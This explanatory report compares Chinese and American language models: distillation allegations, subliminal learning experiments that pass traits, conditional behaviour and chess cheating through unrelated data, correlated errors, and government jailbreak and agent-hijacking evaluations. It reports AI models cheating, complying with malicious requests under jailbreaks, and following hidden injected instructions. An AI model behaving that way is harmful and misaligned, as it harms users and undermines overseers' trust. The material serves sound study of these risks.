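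Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic says it traced the exchanges through IP addresses, account metadata and information from industry partners, but it did not publish those records.

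DeepSeek's share is less than 1 percent of the total, but a set that size can still be useful. It is about a fifth as large as the one used to train DeepSeek's own distilled models. Most of the alleged requests concerned reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, so they would mainly have made the new models resemble Claude in those skills.

Anthropic also says that DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. It infers that DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. If that is right, some of the material for Chinese political tuning came from an American model, and the same distillation could have made DeepSeek's models more like Claude in coding but less like it in politics.

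The accusations continued through the autumn. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that US agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) report that China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless the next day. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US.

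On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It linked more than 15,000 users to the activity and said that people connected with Moonshot were behind a core group of them. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. A later report, based on unnamed sources, said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their newest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that no public technical evidence confirms this and that similar answers alone wouldn't prove it.

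The American companies have a commercial interest in these claims, and Anthropic uses its own to argue for export controls on chips. The American companies' logs could show that someone in China collected the answers, but determining how much of a finished model came from those answers would require the Chinese companies' training records.

### American models trained on Chinese data

The reverse case is better documented because the developer disclosed it. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model. The announcement, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), describes the model as trained from scratch, meaning that it did not start from another model's weights. But it still learned from a foreign model, because the company used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the training data. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’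 first AI model ‘Inkling’* reports that this data went into early post-training and that the company's next model will not depend on outside models for post-training data.

Such data doesn't necessarily transfer censorship. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to resist censorship, and requests for coding or mathematics may never touch a censored subject. But measurements of how much censorship transfers differ. *R1dacted* found almost no censorship in the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, whereas Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* reports that DeepSeek's distilled Llama scored 80.53 for censorship on the company's own test, compared with 0.2 for a Llama distilled from R1 1776.

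### Shared web text

Developers who never use each other's models can still train on the same pages. This may be why the English-language corpora behind Falcon and several American models share a political slant. Chinese-language text may have a similar effect on Chinese and American models. Ko cites a benchmark on which Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed all ten questions about Taiwan in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified characters. NVIDIA's Bolt shows the same kind of gap.

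The web is a plausible common source, though Bolt's Chinese-generated training data could also have contributed. NVIDIA says it tested the model for unwanted bias only in English, so it could easily have missed the gap. Web text and distillation are also hard to separate, because a developer who collects web pages containing chatbot answers trains on the output of other companies' models without querying them.

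### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues coined the term "subliminal learning" for the transfer of traits through unrelated data, such as the number sequences from the misaligned GPT-4.1 described earlier. In the basic experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls or cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove any references to the trait, fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists, and ask the student about its favourite animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), one student fine-tuned only on numbers answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

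Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B when teacher and student came from the same base. It didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. Their explanation depends on shared starting weights, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any text *x*, their outputs differ by about *J*(*x*)Δ, where *J*(*x*) measures how the outputs respond to each weight. A small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by:

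δ = η *J*(*x*)ᵀ *J*(*x*) Δ

Here η is the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

δ · Δ = η ‖*J*(*x*)Δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if *x* is unrelated to the trait. If the student starts from different weights, Δ no longer describes the difference between the models and the guarantee no longer holds.

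Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations along a direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction while the teacher was writing numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. The shift affects the choice of numbers differently in each model. Steering Qwen or OLMo with its own direction made it better at predicting its own numbers, but helped less or not at all with the other model's numbers.

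Later experiments show that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. After training, Qwen named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. Llama named them in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

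In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) distinguished the possible meanings of "the same base". They used Pythia, a family of small research models with versions that differ in starting weights and in the order of training data. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student, and how far those students exceeded their matched controls.

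| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

The last column includes only the students that beat every control, so the typical effect across different models is even smaller. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, which is evidence against the claim that it is only an artifact of LoRA.

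The advantage of a shared base largely disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its finished text. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Anyone who downloads open weights can compute these probabilities. AI Singapore uses this kind of method in practice, listing logit distillation, which works from the scores behind the probabilities, among the training stages of SEA-LION v4.5.

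These results make filtering a weak safeguard when models share an ancestor. A developer could remove every political passage from one Qwen model's answers, fine-tune another Qwen model on the rest, and still pass on part of the first model's dispositions. A Llama model, which is unrelated to Qwen, would be less exposed to hidden signals in number lists. But other studies cited in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that ordinary prose carries traits between model families more readily than numbers do, and much of the data developers generate with other models is prose.

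National tuning is also more complicated than a preference for cats, because its effects usually depend on the subject or the language. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a conditional behaviour can pass between models with the same base. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained only on the teacher's number lists then answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name. In another experiment, students of a model that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent before training. The researchers were partly motivated by the possibility of models with secret loyalties to a government, but they did not try to transmit a political position in any of these experiments.

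### National models without a foreign parent

Switzerland's Apertus and the surviving Korean entries are attempts to avoid inherited weights altogether, so they should be free of faults that come only from copied parameters. There is much less evidence that such models behave differently in other ways. The Korean contest didn't provide any, because the judges ranked the models' quality and checked their origins.

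Separate pretraining may not make much difference on ordinary political questions, judging by Bhatia and colleagues' results on immigration. A separate corpus could matter more on subjects that a state censors.

A domestic developer also doesn't guarantee different behaviour. In Frank's screen, an Upstage model was among those that censored Chinese subjects more than Western ones. The screen used so few prompts that this could be noise, but it could also come from web text or from training data that a Chinese model had generated. Auditing the weights for copying would not detect either source.

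## Comparisons of errors and unsafe conduct across countries

Copied weights, distillation and shared web text can all make models alike, and tracing a model's ancestry reveals only some of these influences. It is more direct to check whether models fail on the same inputs. If national tuning is a thin layer over much the same model, a Chinese and an American model should make similar mistakes on subjects neither government cares about, and behave similarly when someone asks them to do harm.

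### How often two models fail together

Take again the ministry that runs two models side by side, and suppose each fails on 5 percent of inputs. If the failures are independent, both models fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of inputs. If the failures have a correlation of ρ, the joint rate for two models with the same failure rate *p* is:

*P*(both fail) = *p*² + ρ *p* (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.05 and ρ = 0.6, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.0285, or 3.1 percent, about 12 times the rate under independence. When one model fails, the other also fails 62 percent of the time, so the second model still catches 38 percent of the first one's failures. A ministry that assumed independence would expect it to catch 95 percent.

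Two models can also give different wrong answers to the same question. If the ministry acts only when the models agree, it will act on a wrong answer only when both give the same one. So it needs to know how often both models are wrong and how often their wrong answers match.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often models' wrong answers match.

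| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

A regression then showed which pairs agreed most. On HELM, having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while accuracy mattered much more. For two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts an agreement of:

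0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 = 0.737

The HELM models came from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but the regression had no term for country. Since sharing a company made so little difference, a large effect of sharing a country seems unlikely. It is still possible, because many pairs from different companies probably shared a country too, which would hide part of the effect. The data are public, so other researchers could add a term for country.

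A company's name can also be a poor guide to which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the American company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

They also simulated a job market to see how such correlations affect applicants. Twenty models rated 60 résumés, and each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been too weak for any sensible firm to interview. The simulation also used only American models and France's Mistral, so it can't show whether adding Chinese models would have left fewer applicants without an interview.

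### Similar mistakes in more capable models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an older measure called error consistency. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, *c*, and compares it with the share that their accuracies would produce by chance:

κ = (*c* observed − *c* expected) / (1 − *c* expected)

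Two independent models with 90 percent accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of questions. If the observed share is 91 percent, κ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. When both models have the same error rate, κ equals the correlation ρ in the formula for joint failure. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability that each model gives to each answer.

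They applied it to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Leaving out pairs from the same developer excludes the most obviously related models, but one developer may still have trained its models on another's outputs.

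The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models. Post-training may therefore make different developers' models more alike on ordinary questions, even where it makes them differ on political ones. However, the main analysis doesn't compare countries.

The same researchers had nine models judge written answers from 39 models. All nine judges, including the American ones, tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen's 41 percent. The larger Qwen's leniency towards its relative may therefore reflect similar mistakes rather than national favouritism.

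### Hard questions as a common cause

Models may also fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose 10 percent of questions are hard, and each of two models misses a random half of these but none of the easy ones. Each model fails on 5 percent of all questions, and both fail on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent. That is ten times the 0.25 percent expected if their failures were independent, and it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, even though the models have nothing in common beyond finding the same questions hard.

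Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a standard method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as:

*P*(correct) = Φ(*a*ᵢ θⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ reflects how hard the question is, and *a*ᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Once the analysis accounted for question difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

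This correction can remove too much of the correlation between models' errors. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations almost vanished, although these models probably share a lot of training data. In such an analysis, any mistake that all the models make looks like evidence that the question is hard. The correlations reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers.

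The same problem would affect a comparison between countries. If every current model has learned the same false claim from the web, the method treats a question about that claim as hard and detects no shared fault. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the HELM models are fairly independent or so alike that the method misses the similarity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the other models in a test to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are, so the same objection applies to it.

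The ministry doesn't need to know whether its two models fail together because the questions are hard or because the models share a fault, since they fail together equally often either way. But the cause matters for the claim that models from all countries are the same underneath, because two very different models can both fail on a question simply because it is hard.

### Chinese and Western models on the same tasks

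Several smaller studies compare Chinese and Western models more directly. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma to check claims against fixed evidence. Its hypothesis was that a reviewer from a different model family would share fewer errors with the model it reviewed. But the errors of Gemma and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen were more alike than those of any other pair of different models, including the two sizes of Qwen. Using Gemma as the reviewer did not reduce the share of errors that got through.

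The benefit came from combining a model that tended not to commit itself with a more decisive one. Replacing the larger Qwen with the arrangement whose errors least resembled its own (κ = 0.34) raised accuracy by 10.0 percentage points. Replacing it with the arrangement whose errors were most similar (κ = 0.65) raised accuracy by only 3.0 points. If two models each failed 5 percent of the time, these κ values would mean that both failed together in 1.9 and 3.3 percent of cases, respectively. The study covers only six arrangements and fairly small models, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

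Software research gives some support for combining models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that in one experiment, a majority vote among three versions of a program written by AI agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it reviews, combining models brought less than half the gain in reliability that independence would predict. The result depended far more on which models the researchers combined than on the programming language or the prompt.

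*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also found a division that doesn't follow nationality. On 62 tasks, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini did much better than the rest, and their errors correlated at only 0.12. The weaker models, including the American Llama and the Chinese DeepSeek, shared error patterns. This conflicts with the trend Goel and colleagues found, since the two best models were the least alike. The weaker models may look similar partly because they scored near the limit of the scale.

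*CIBuzzBench* (2026), which asked six leading models to choose the English equivalent of Chinese internet slang, found a clearer national difference. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong, they usually picked an expression used similarly in conversation but with the wrong meaning or tone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max were more likely to mistakenly choose a literal translation, and so was Zhipu's GLM-5.2 when the instructions were in English.

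These are large, recent models, so the difference isn't limited to the small ones that researchers usually examine. But the figures describe only the kinds of mistake each model makes, and two models can fail on the same questions in different ways. Literal errors also made up a smaller share of all six models' mistakes when the instructions were in Chinese. The difference could therefore come entirely from the balance of English and Chinese in the training text rather than from national post-training.

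Models' knowledge also varies by country. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) found that American models did worse than Chinese ones on traditional Chinese culture, particularly on fill-in-the-blank questions and on the deeds of famous people. An American and a Chinese model would presumably miss the same questions less often on these subjects than on school science.

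The test language can change the result of a comparison between countries. *SWORD* (2026) tested Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and Qwen3 on statements in several languages, some with deliberate factual errors. In English, the models largely judged the same statements correctly. On the false statements, Llama's and Mistral's performance differed between Western and Asian languages, while Qwen3's was more uniform. Qwen3's results were more uniform because it tended to answer "false", so they don't show that its knowledge is more consistent.

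*SWORD* also measures overlap only among correct answers:

overlap = statements both models got right / statements at least one got right

If two models each had 90 percent accuracy and their correct answers were independent, their overlap would be 0.81 / 0.99, or 82 percent. The models may therefore agree so often in English mainly because they all do well in it.

### Open-ended answers and stated values

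Requests with no single right answer can reveal more of a model's habits than multiple-choice tests, which mostly measure knowledge. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were.

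The average similarity between pairs of different models mostly ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the American model was almost as close to DeepSeek as the Chinese one. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' outputs as possible explanations but do not test them.

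Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used to count answers as converging.

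The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. There is also no human baseline. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 80.5 percent of metaphors about time involved a river, but people might choose rivers nearly as often.

The criticism applies less to the comparison between countries. DeepSeek's similarity scores with Qwen-Max and GPT-4o come from the same requests, so any inflation should affect both about equally. But the comparison covers only two pairs of models, on English requests. Schaeffer and colleagues' own tests can't extend it, because all 15 models came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

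*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' stated values with those of Chinese and American participants, using survey questions such as whether abortion is justifiable. It varied the language and the nationality the model was told to adopt. According to its subtitle, "U.S. Values Persist in Chinese LLMs". If so, a Chinese developer's political tuning leaves many of a model's other attitudes close to those of American models. But stated values are weak evidence of what a model will do when given a task.

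Two studies found even higher correlations, but they tested only American models and so provide no evidence about Chinese ones. In *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), Gemini, GPT and Claude misjudged what people in nine countries consider important about their own culture, and their errors correlated at about 0.97. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

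The forecasting figures are also high partly because of how the study defines an error:

error = forecast probability − outcome

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always say 50 percent would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information about the events.

### Agents in the same scenario

An agent is a model that can act through tools such as email or a web browser. To test agents for misconduct, researchers put models from several developers into the same invented situation and record whether they do something harmful, as in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). If most of the models misbehave, this does not necessarily mean that they share a harmful disposition.

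The scenario may instead explain the similarity, just as a hard question can make unrelated models fail. If a scenario leads each of two models to cause harm in 80 percent of runs, independently of each other, both will cause harm in 64 percent of paired runs, with no common cause except the scenario. A scenario with only one effective way to reach a goal will make models look alike even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

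A better test would vary the scenario in many ways, such as adding harmless options, removing the threat to the agent's goal, or translating everything into Chinese. If these changes affected models from both countries by similar amounts, that would be better evidence of a shared disposition than a high rate of unsafe conduct in one dramatic case. It still would not show whether the disposition came from web text, similar post-training or emergent misalignment.

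Researchers can also test how agents respond to hijacking attacks, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Government evaluations have compared Chinese and American models on these attacks, with less similar results.

### Government evaluations of Chinese models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. The American models complied with 8 percent. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average,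 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

These gaps are very large, but they don't show that the models differ fundamentally. Qi and colleagues found that American models' refusals can depend mostly on the first few words of an answer. DeepSeek may differ from its American competitors mainly in having shallower safety training.

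A large gap between two models also doesn't make them a good pair. A service could release an answer only when both an American model and R1-0528 provide one. If the models failed independently, it would release harmful answers to 0.94 × 0.08 = 7.5 percent of these requests, compared with 8 percent for the American model alone. Even if their refusals overlapped as little as possible, the rate would still be 2 percent. A second model helps most when it refuses harmful requests that the first one answers, which a model that rarely refuses under attack can seldom do.

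A later Chinese model did better on some of these tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that 31 publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models tested but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak, but never refused to develop an exploit when working as an agent. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones.

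The set-up of the safety tests favoured the American models. CAISI used its own servers to run GLM-5.2 from the published weights, but tested the American models as the public gets them, with system-level safeguards, including special classifiers where the developer used them. Part of the gap may therefore come from filters around the American models rather than their weights.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and reported that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the test doesn't compare safeguards between countries. Kimi K3 was less capable, reaching step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared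 with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

### Country, laboratory, effort or capability

Country is a weak explanation for these safety results because the Chinese models differ from one another. GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than the other Chinese models in the same assessment, although their developers all work under the same national rules. Political answers also vary by laboratory. In its December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528. In English, it agreed with only 7 percent, fewer than R1-0528.

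National rules may still influence where a company puts its effort. But China's refusal test gives developers little reason to make refusals hard to jailbreak, and the American procurement rules don't require it. The American companies' better results are therefore probably due more to their own choices, and perhaps to having more money and staff for safety work, than to national rules.

Differences in capability don't seem to be the whole explanation. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the American models in its safety tests, yet GLM-5.2 answered far more of the sensitive biology questions. Similar ability in one field doesn't guarantee similar ability in another, but the comparison makes it less likely that GLM-5.2 was too weak to recognise a dangerous request.

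The effect of publishing weights is harder to separate from the effect of nationality, because most of the Chinese models in these tests are open and most of the American ones are closed. The 2025 evaluation included gpt-oss, an open-weight American model, but NIST's summary gives only one combined jailbreak figure for the American models. A fairer test would run open models from both countries without filters, and separately compare the companies' hosted services with their usual safeguards.

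The evaluators also have a national interest in the results. In NIST's announcement, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the DeepSeek study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan also instructs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. This doesn't mean the measurements are wrong, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes several results that reflect well on the Chinese company. A British institute also took part in the Kimi K3 test, but it belongs to an allied government. Chinese evaluators would have the opposite interest, so a result would be much more convincing if American and Chinese institutions both reproduced it with the same models and settings.
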